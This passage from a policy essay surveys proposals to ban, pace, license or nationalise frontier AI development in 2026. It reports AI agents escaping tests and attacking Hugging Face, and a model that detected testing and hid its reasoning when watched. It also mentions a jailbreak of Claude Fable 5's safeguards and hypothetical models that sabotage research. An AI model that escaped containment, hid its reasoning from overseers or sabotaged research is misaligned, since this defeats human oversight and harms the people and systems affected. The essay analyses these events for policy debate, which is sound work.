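| Anything else over 10²² | Needs written approval from US and Chinese inspectors |
| Up to 10²² | Free |

These limits are strict enough that nobody could train a model with as much computation as DeepSeek-V3 without an exemption. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model when the draft appeared, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The treaty's technical body could grant exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, and companies could keep running their existing models.

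Article V would move every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. On the draft's assumptions, they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ useful operations a second. At that rate, they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. A small unmonitored cluster could therefore train a minor model but would be too slow to be much use for training a forbidden one.

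Limits on computing power would not work for long if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁴ in a little over four years. So Article VIII restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training outside monitored facilities, and on better AI chips. States could not fund, teach or publish research that the technical body prohibited. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. Under Article IX, officials could interview AI researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies employ around 5,000 of them.

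The United States and China would join first and together form the Executive Council, which could act only if both agreed. Other states would have a reason to join because members could buy and use AI chips under supervision, while sales to non-members would normally be refused. Inspectors and national intelligence agencies would check compliance.

A state that refused to join and tried to build superintelligence would first face sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, Article XII would let members sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Other members would agree in advance not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. The article rules out regime change and annexation, and the Council would review each attack afterwards. But because the Council works by consensus, either founding member could apparently block a finding against itself.

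The November 2025 draft already looks dated in one respect. Scher and colleagues thought it safe to let companies keep running existing models because those models did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much. METR has since estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic roughly doubled, largely because of AI assistance. If that is right, inspectors would have to monitor what companies use their models for as well as what they train. Scher and colleagues warned that monitoring use would be harder and more invasive, and might become impossible.

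### Banning recursive self-improvement

Some members of Congress want to prohibit an earlier step, AI building its own successors. Casar says his bill would immediately halt the capacity "for AI to develop new AI instead of humans", in a press release reproduced in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna announced a separate bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, which would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. California's proposed cap would limit the process without banning it.

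A ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI) has a practical advantage over a ban on superintelligence alone, because it would apply before AI research became too fast for a legislature to keep up with.

It is hard to define how much human involvement makes the process legal. Khanna wants to ban AI that improves itself and modifies its objectives without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. A company could perhaps comply by having an employee approve each step, even if the employee understood little of it. A stricter law might require people to choose the research direction or write a share of the code. Anthropic says Claude already writes most of its code, so such a law would force the company to undo a good deal of automation, which may be what the law's supporters want.

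### Objections and replies

Critics say the law cannot define superintelligence. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that computers have long beaten people at particular tasks, so a regulator would have to decide when a system had become better at too many of them. For example, the press release for the Sanders–Casar bill refers to AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains", but a summary quoted in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. A prosecutor could argue that some existing models meet the second definition.

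Prohibitionists can reply that instead of measuring intelligence, the law can forbid large training runs, as MIRI's draft does, and let an agency adjust the limit as methods improve. This seems a good reply, but it makes the ban much broader, because most runs above the limit would not produce a superintelligence. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably tell in advance how dangerous a model will be. If they are right, a crude limit on computing power is easier to defend than a precise definition that nobody can apply.

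Another objection is that rivals would cheat on a ban. ControlAI's *How to Help* replies that a race to superintelligence has no winner, because the first country to build it would only be the first to cause a catastrophe. Whether that deters cheating depends on what each government believes. Suppose a government values a superintelligence it controls at +100, one that escapes at −1,000, and a ban that everyone keeps at 0. It is better off cheating only if its chance of keeping control, by its own estimate, is above 1,000/1,100, or 91%. If it values an escape at only −100, the threshold falls to 50%. And a government that expects its rival to cheat may build anyway, since it will face the danger either way.

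So the ban requires the US and Chinese governments to accept something close to the first premise. Scher and colleagues wrote that in mid-2025 neither was worried enough. Miotti adds that cheating would be hard for now, because TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced AI chips with machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. He also cites the record on nuclear weapons, which no state has used in war since 1945. But India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired them despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The world has survived those failures, but prohibitionists themselves argue that it might not survive one failure of a superintelligence ban.

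A ban would also delay benefits. After Representative Yassamin Ansari called for one in November, a man who said he had terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider, because AI-powered research might save him. Scher and colleagues say that medical AI could continue under their treaty, but they accept that the treaty would mean giving up some useful capabilities and would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

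A rough calculation shows how much delay might be worth accepting. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's 8 billion. Suppose, very generously to the objection, that a safe superintelligence would prevent all those deaths from the day it arrived. Someone who cared only about people now alive should then accept up to about 13 years of delay to cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points (10 ÷ 0.75). MIRI expects that its halt might last decades. A 30-year halt would have to cut the risk by more than 22 points to be justified on this basis. The case for a long halt is much stronger for someone who also counts future generations, who would never exist if humanity died out.

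Many liberals worry that enforcing a ban would itself require great power. Governments would track chips and researchers, and might bomb a country that had attacked nobody. If that country had nuclear weapons, the attack could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse some of these powers, and propose narrow legal authority and transparency as safeguards. They also argue that having no ban would be worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence.

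That last argument is hard to reconcile with the first premise, because a small group cannot use a superintelligence to rule if nobody can control one. The argument is more relevant to people who think control is possible, since they have to worry about who would have it.

### How long a ban would last

The Statement and MIRI's draft both propose conditional bans. Khanna's ban on self-improving AI would also be temporary, while the Sanders–Casar bill combines a temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence. The prohibitionists' main argument supports only a conditional ban, because its first premise would be false if someone found a reliable way to control superintelligence. A permanent ban needs a further reason, perhaps that a superintelligence would give too much power to whoever controlled it, or that no government could be trusted to judge when it was safe.

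Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting their ban, such as a years-long record of solving alignment problems and a consensus that the methods would work on a superintelligence. Researchers would have to reach that consensus without having built a superintelligence, and some would surely dissent. Since either the United States or China could veto any amendment, the conditional treaty could stay in force long after most scientists thought its conditions had been met. By contrast, a later Congress could repeal a "permanent" American statute.

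## Pacing and licensing frontier development

Supporters of pacing and licensing would let companies keep building more capable AI, but only at a limited speed and under conditions that outsiders can enforce. Like the prohibitionists, they think nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence. They are more hopeful that developers can learn how as they build, if competition stops forcing them to hurry.

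### The employees' letter and Amodei's three steps

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter from employees of frontier developers, called for an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). It did not call for an immediate slowdown, so someone could sign it without having decided what pace of development would be too fast.

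In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow down. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it was helping to build its own successors, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical collective. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

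In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone how to control stronger ones. He thinks researchers could make good use of an extra year or two now, because today's models can deceive, cheat and hack. But this argument seems to support a halt about as well as a slowdown, since researchers could go on studying today's models during a halt. His case against a halt therefore depends on his other reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. The commentator thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei never explains why he believes companies can do this.

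The September plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check how it trains models as well as test the finished ones. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The first step makes the other two more credible because it lets outsiders check whether developers are keeping to what was agreed.

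Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Elon Musk also endorsed the plan, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding them back would do little about Amodei's first concern, what companies do with models internally.

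Voluntary promises are also fragile. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though outside testers had told the company that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe. In their tests, Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. OpenAI's safety framework also allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

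By 30 November Amodei was asking for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out his five principles for companies at or near the frontier:

- They would have to assess the risks before starting to train a new frontier model, using it internally or releasing it, and to disclose serious incidents.
- A government body or approved outsiders would test and audit their models, and the authorities could block one that posed an unacceptable risk.
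- Independent evaluators would have employee-like access.
- After a large gain in capability, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next generation. An agency could extend the wait.
- The authorities could halt the training or use of a model whose safety and security fell short of the standard for its level of capability.

Anthropic is testing a 14-day version of the waiting period that exempts safety work, and has delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei calls those six weeks very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

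Amodei's principles don't settle whether developers must prove that their models are safe or regulators must prove that they are dangerous. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and Korinek, 2024) argued that developers of the riskiest systems should have to make a "safety case", an argument backed by evidence that the model poses no unacceptable risk. Aircraft makers and drug companies already work under similar rules. The paper opposed making regulators prove danger because companies know far more about their own models. If Astra's testers were right that nobody could tell whether the model was safe, OpenAI could have released it under a rule that required the regulator to prove danger, but not under one that required the company to prove safety.

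### One model under California's proposal

The most detailed government plan is *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released on 18 November. He ordered it in September, after AI agents broke out of tests at OpenAI and Anthropic (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). State agencies wrote it with four outside experts. It has no legal force, and the legislature, which returns on 7 December, would have to pass laws to carry it out.

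If the legislature adopted the whole proposal and a company in San Francisco then started training a new frontier model, baseline standards for safety, security and transparency would apply throughout training, development and release. The state, not the company, would set these standards. An independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the state, would turn them into tests. The state could revoke the organisation's licence if the organisation lost its independence or technical skill.

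During training, the company would have to disclose how much computing power it was using to automate AI development. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement (RSI), according to the governor's press release, reproduced in Random Lengths News. If officials decided that the company was handing too much of its research to the new model, they could make the company cut back. The legislature would still have to decide how to measure how much of the research the model was doing, or let an agency decide.

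The verifier would keep assessing the model and give the state its unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. That would be a large change from METR's work at Anthropic, where the company redacted key evidence from the published report. A regulator would see such evidence, though competitors and the public might still not.

If an agent running on the model escapes from a test and enters another company's computers, the model's developer might not have to report it under SB 53, California's current law. According to CalMatters, the law requires reports only of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that have materialised. The experts want the state to widen the definition of a reportable incident and to cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

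The Hugging Face case shows that it also matters when the clock starts. If it had started on 20 July, when OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, a 48-hour rule would have required a report by 22 July, and a 15-day rule by 4 August. A 48-hour clock starting with the attack on 11 July would have run out on 13 July, a week before OpenAI reached that conclusion.

Finally, if the company could not or would not contain the agent, officials could order a halt. They would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, or of a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. The company would already have had to show that it could shut the model down. The order would take effect immediately, and the company could then challenge it in court and seek a temporary injunction. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and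 lift the order once the danger had passed. California's emergency services office would investigate every such order afterwards.

This plan licenses verifiers rather than developers, so it is milder than the licensing that Anderljung and Korinek had in mind. CalMatters notes that it deals only with catastrophic risk, which state law defines as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or damage. The plan does not cover lost jobs or discrimination.

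### What a speed limit would measure

A cap on recursive self-improvement (RSI) has to limit something that an inspector can count. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, suggests computing power. A company would have to use at least 70% of its computing power to run existing models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results it publishes, leaving at most 5% for making AI more capable.

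As an example with an invented starting point, take a company with 100,000 AI chips.

| Use | Chips before the rule | Chips after |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 40,000 | 70,000 |
| Safety research | 10,000 | 25,000 |
| Making AI more capable | 50,000 | 5,000 |

A training run that would have kept 50,000 chips busy for two months would take 20 months on 5,000. The company would lose less than this suggests, because some safety research also makes AI more capable. The AI Futures Project assumes that this spillover is equivalent to another 5% of the chips, or 5,000, which would make the effective cut fivefold rather than tenfold. The company could also earn more from customers in the meantime, so the rule would hurt the company less than one that left chips idle.

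The publication requirement exists because a regulator can't easily tell safety research from capabilities research. If a company used its safety chips to make better models, it would pay for the computing and then have to give the results to its rivals. The company would also have to promise not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outside. Otherwise it could have a friendly customer do its research and send back the results.

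Some evidence suggests that less computing power means slower progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that improvements in methods also depend on growth in computing. In this model, if that growth slows as OpenAI's projections imply, AI that can do month-long tasks with 80% reliability arrives about seven years later than under a simple extrapolation. The experimental support for the model is limited and dates from before AI did much of the research at frontier developers.

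A percentage limit also allows a company more chips as it grows. If the company in the example doubled its stock of chips every year, its 5% share would again be 50,000 chips in a little over three years. The AI Futures Project concedes that a fixed percentage provides most of the extra time while models are relatively weak, and that the time would be more valuable later, when models are more dangerous but can also help with safety research.

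An alternative is to limit which models may do AI research. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing only models that finished training at least nine months ago, which is at least three times as long as Amodei's waiting period. If a company finished a new model every three months, Amodei's rule would keep its researchers up to one model behind, and the nine-month rule would keep them about three behind. A model that would sabotage research, or give its successor its own goals, would have to wait nine months for the chance. People who doubt that AI can speed up research much have little reason to oppose the rule, because if they are right, it would slow research only slightly.

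In the long run, the AI Futures Project would prefer to limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that each company causes an existential catastrophe, and the government might allow each company a risk of, say, 1% a month. A company could then go faster if it used safer methods. Three companies that each ran that risk for 18 months would together have a 42% chance of causing a catastrophe (1 − 0.99⁵⁴). The AI Futures Project admits that the limit is enormously high, and compares it with the one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour that US aviation rules allow. It proposes such a figure because it thinks that racing at full speed might carry a 75% risk. Prohibitionists would surely see both the 1% limit and the 75% estimate as reasons to stop development.

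Supporters of pacing also disagree about when to start. The AI Futures Project is confident that governments should pace development aggressively once AI can fully automate programming. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030, and some members would start pacing now. Fist and colleagues would first specify the level of automated research that poses severe risks, and push companies to shift resources only if they exceed that level.

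### Private regulators

California's licensed verifiers resemble an idea that one of the report's four experts, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, developed with Jack Clark of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the technical skill to write good rules for AI, while companies have the skill but also a reason to regulate themselves leniently. They propose that governments decide what outcomes they want, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find the cheapest ways to meet the government's goals, and the government would check their results and withdraw licences from those that fell short.

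This could produce better tests faster than a government agency would, but a regulator that needs customers can also attract them by being lenient. Suppose a regulator has three clients, each paying $5 million a year, and would lose one of them by reporting a damaging finding. If it hides the finding and the state catches it, it loses its licence and all $15 million a year. Leniency is therefore more profitable unless the chance of getting caught is above one in three. With 20 clients the threshold would be only 5%, but there are far fewer than 20 frontier developers.

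Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the labs", according to CalMatters. To address this, the experts say the state should consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose them. In June, Anthropic also proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators to stop companies from shopping for the most lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

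Assignment is probably the right choice with so few companies to audit, but it removes much of the competition that was supposed to make a regulatory market better than an ordinary agency. The state would have to reward good verifiers itself, for example by giving more work to those that found the most serious problems.

An independent auditor also needs access. thezvi says that the companies have given evaluators some access, but not to everything employees can see, partly to protect trade secrets. He adds that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept a different one for its real decisions. A law, unlike a voluntary promise, could compel fuller access. But the state would then hold some of the world's most valuable industrial secrets and have to protect them from spies.

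### The laws already on the books

Several governments have enacted parts of this system. CalMatters describes the Illinois and New York laws as similar to SB 53, which mainly requires transparency.

| Law | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | In force; the European Commission can enforce them since August 2026 | Makes developers of the most capable models assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand information, test models, impose fines and order a model off the EU market |
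| California SB 53 | Signed 2025 | Makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days |
| California SB 813 | Signed 2026 | Sets up a framework for independent verification organisations |
| California AB 1405 | Signed 2026 | Creates a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed | Imposes duties similar to SB 53's |
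| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours |

The EU's powers are the strongest of these, since the Commission can remove a model from a market of about 450 million people. But they apply mainly to models on the European market, which may not include a new model that a company uses only for its own research in California. None of the American laws in the table limits how fast companies can develop AI.

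In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan outlined a revised FRONTIER Act in November. It would set a federal minimum for AI safety rules and add RSI as a new category of catastrophic risk. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy announced a separate SAFE AI Act on the same day. Hashim and colleagues think either bill might have a chance, but they expect faster action from the states. They think California could well pass the report's proposals early next year, or a similar law limiting the share of computing that companies use for research and development, much as the AI Futures Project recommends.

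### Who would benefit, and who would be in charge

Critics suspect that companies like Anthropic want rules that only they can afford. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, argues that Amodei's plan would let incumbents write the rules and then keep new competitors out. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that competition pushes companies towards recklessness, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race whose speed Amodei wants to set. He doesn't think the industry should police itself.

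Anderljung and Korinek accepted that regulation might concentrate the market. In response, they argued that the rules should cover only the few companies that can afford to build frontier models, while governments subsidise smaller developers and use competition law against the largest. Laws in this area often apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, though Lawfare reports that startups say they still bear the burden. California's experts propose adding a surcharge to auditors' fees to help fund CalCompute, a public computing service meant to widen access to AI.

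Depending on its design, a speed limit could favor incumbents. A rule requiring companies to spend 70% of their computing on customers would need an exemption for small companies, because a new company with no product has no customers. Without that exemption, the rule would strongly protect incumbents. A waiting period would be easier on newcomers if it applied only to models that advanced the frontier, because it would then hold back the leaders most.

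Le Pogam also complains that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but says nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Court review and the least-restrictive-measure rule partly answer this, as does the AI Futures Project's preference for rules that leave officials little discretion. A limit on computing applies equally to every frontier company, but under a risk limit, an official who dislikes a company could pressure the assessors who estimate its risk. This is a good reason to start with the cruder computing limit, even though a well-run risk limit would be better targeted.

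Many people who want these rules would rather Congress made them, because a single state's authority is limited. In 2023 the US Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although almost all the farms were in other states. That decision helps California if it wants to set conditions for models sold to Californians. It helps much less if a company moves its research to Texas and uses the model only there. But many of the researchers and headquarters are already in California, and moving them would be slow and expensive.

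Congress could also override, or preempt, state rules. Supporters argue that companies should not have to obey fifty different regulators. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* accepted preemption if the federal rules were at least as strict and the preemption was "surgical", leaving issues such as child safety to the states. By November Amodei had moved closer to the critics. He now wants federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas, and he does not want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits when its carelessness causes harm. The revised FRONTIER Act takes the same approach to state law. President Trump opposes a slowdown, so California may have its rules before any federal law exists to conflict with them.

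The most common objection to pacing is that China would catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would take about a year if the United States slowed down alone. China is only four to eight months behind now, but much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods, and a slowdown would leave fewer new ones to copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* similarly estimates that China is six or seven months behind now and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow the American companies so closely. The article concludes that limits on computing or automated research would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

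So the United States could probably slow down first, but not for long. A year is at the low end of what Amodei says researchers need, and the AI Futures Project thinks only an international agreement could give them several years.

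## Putting the state in charge of superintelligence

If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, governments probably won't leave it to private companies for long, and perhaps they shouldn't. People who take this view think licensing is too weak, because a licensed company still chooses what to build. They want national-security officials to direct the work, decide who may take part, and control the result.

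### Aschenbrenner's project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known version of the argument in June 2024, in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*. He presents it mainly as a prediction that the US government will step in once AI does something frightening enough, such as hacking critical systems by itself, and that some form of government project will exist by 2027 or 2028. He compares this to the US response to covid, which went within weeks from complacency to shutdowns and trillions of dollars of spending.

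Aschenbrenner also thinks the government should step in, partly because of espionage. A trained model is a file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. He doubts that a private company could keep the weights from a Chinese intelligence service that made stealing them its first priority. The government could vet and monitor researchers, move them to secure buildings and guard the data centres. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier developer already.

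Aschenbrenner also wants the state in charge because he thinks a chief executive should not command a superintelligence, just as one should not command a nuclear arsenal. American companies make parts for nuclear weapons but may not possess a complete one. Courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, whereas he says the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed the first time they were tested.

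He also expects companies to neglect safety because of competition, and regulators to be too slow. Someone might have only days to decide whether to delay a training run by three months, given ambiguous safety data and a new report that China had stolen the model's weights.

Aschenbrenner expects the government to work with AI companies much as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, so the project need not mean nationalisation. The leading companies might merge, more or less voluntarily, in a joint venture. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Congress and even the vice-president did not know about the Manhattan Project, so he suggests that the Senate confirm the new project's leaders. Companies could develop civilian uses once the most dangerous period had passed.

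The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was close to the kind of demonstration Aschenbrenner predicted, but the leading companies remain separate. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) questions the assumptions behind his timeline. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that treating AI as a matter of national security is itself dangerous. It also argues that he neglects the option of a pause and is too pessimistic about international cooperation. Aschenbrenner himself is not confident that a government project would be competent, and recalls that Enrico Fermi waited months for the first $6,000 of federal money for his atomic research. His case against the companies seems stronger than his case that the state would do better.

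### Deterrence by sabotage

An American project would also alarm other countries. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for sole control of superintelligence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The paper proposes that states deter each other from such bids, keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors (nonproliferation), and use AI to strengthen their own economies and armed forces (competitiveness).

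They call the deterrence part Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state threatens to disable a rival's project before it succeeds, whereas a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack. The state would start with covert cyberattacks and could go as far as strikes on data centres.

Each state therefore has to monitor its rivals. The main warning sign would be an "intelligence recursion", the paper's term for fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, which could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one.

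*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage is credible. States have the motive, because none could trust a rival's promise to use superintelligence peacefully. They also have the means, because frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide underground easily, security at most companies is lax, and the supply chain for AI chips is fragile. An attacker would not need to admit responsibility, since the risk of sabotage can deter states regardless of who carries it out.

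Observation looks like the weakest step. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that observation is harder than MAIM's inventors acknowledge. Even with inside access to Anthropic, METR could only estimate a wide range for the speed-up from AI, and a foreign spy agency would usually know less.

False alarms could make this very dangerous. Suppose 10 of 100 large AI projects are real bids for superintelligence, and an intelligence service flags 80% of those but also 10% of the other 90. It would flag eight real bids and nine ordinary projects. If it attacked every project it flagged, more than half of its attacks would be mistakes.

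David Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections it takes months to years.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raise a different problem. A state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or its rivals destroy it, so a state that thinks it has even a 10% chance of finishing despite sabotage may prefer to continue unless it would suffer some further penalty. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting a project against sabotage is expensive, and that a state that ignored repeated warnings would face stronger measures. Stronger measures could make the threat work, but only by putting more than the project at risk, which brings the two sides closer to war.

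Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. He and Oscar Delaney doubt that either side would gain a decisive advantage, since the United States and China are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a recursion could change this quickly. They add that many of the dangers their critics describe come from the race and would exist without MAIM. That seems right, but it makes MAIM a more convincing description of the danger than a remedy for it. The remedy would have to come from the inspections and agreed red lines that Hendrycks and Khoja also recommend, which the new US–China dialogue on AI might eventually discuss.

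MAIM also conflicts with Aschenbrenner's plan. He wants the state to protect its data centres from sabotage and win the race, while Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals might see heavy protection as a drastic escalation. Researchers at the think tank RAND have proposed less threatening strategies. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making a country more resilient, so that it has less to fear if a rival wins the race. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances.

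### Between regulation and ownership

A government can take charge of part of a company's work without owning the company.

| Arrangement | What the state decides | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | The terms on which it buys AI | What to build and sell to everyone else |
| Security rules | Who may work on a model and how to guard it | What to build and sell |
| Emergency powers | Whether to suspend a model or restrict its users in a crisis | Everything in normal times |
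| Veto over release | Whether each new model may go on sale | What to train and use internally |
| Joint project | Research goals, staffing and location, together with the companies | Civilian products, within limits |
| Ownership | Potentially everything | Whatever the state delegates |

These powers can overlap, and a large customer can influence a company far beyond the terms of a contract. Some people propose that the state take a minority stake in AI companies to share their profits, which would give it far less control than full ownership.

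### What the US government did in 2026

President Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order on AI testing planned for 21 May. The San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models* reports that he disliked the text and did not want to endanger America's lead. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* says that draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, while the San Mateo Daily Journal describes it as voluntary.

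Trump signed a revised version on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) invites developers to give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. It states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

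Ten days later, the government forced a model off the market with a different tool, export controls. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners working on cyberdefence. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department barred foreigners from both on 12 June. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

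According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the cause was that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. The company still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests.

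The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The administration had just disclaimed mandatory preclearance but was now approving a model, though under a different law. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

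These events show that Commerce and the intelligence agencies hold competing powers. The June order lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Department of War, use a classified test to decide which models the order covers. Commerce is only consulted on the design of the process. But Commerce controls exports, and its testing centre, CAISI, examined Anthropic's new safeguards. In principle, a company could satisfy the NSA and still lose its customers because of an order from Commerce.

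In October, days after AI executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" and gave the coordinating role to its head, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* lists the other members as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the federal personnel office. None of them comes from the Commerce Department. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

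When Trump created the force, he had just ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in most non-statutory documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), so its name is no evidence that officials think superintelligence exists. The force is a coordinating body rather than a research laboratory, so it is not Aschenbrenner's project. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the federal government's role, which puts the deadline at about 1 February 2027. It will also review how companies report hacks and other incidents. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in October that the administration wanted to understand the benefits and dangers before deciding how much to regulate, according to IANS's *US forms high-level task force to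 regulate AI superintelligence* (2026).

### Speed, secrecy and political abuse

The Fable 5 case supports the claim that the executive can act quickly. Commerce intervened three days after the model's release, far faster than a legislature could have passed a law. But Commerce may have acted on weak evidence. If Anthropic's tests were accurate, the government cut off users around the world, including people using Mythos 5 to defend computer systems, because of something that weaker models could already do. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, although it reports that CAISI also found its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

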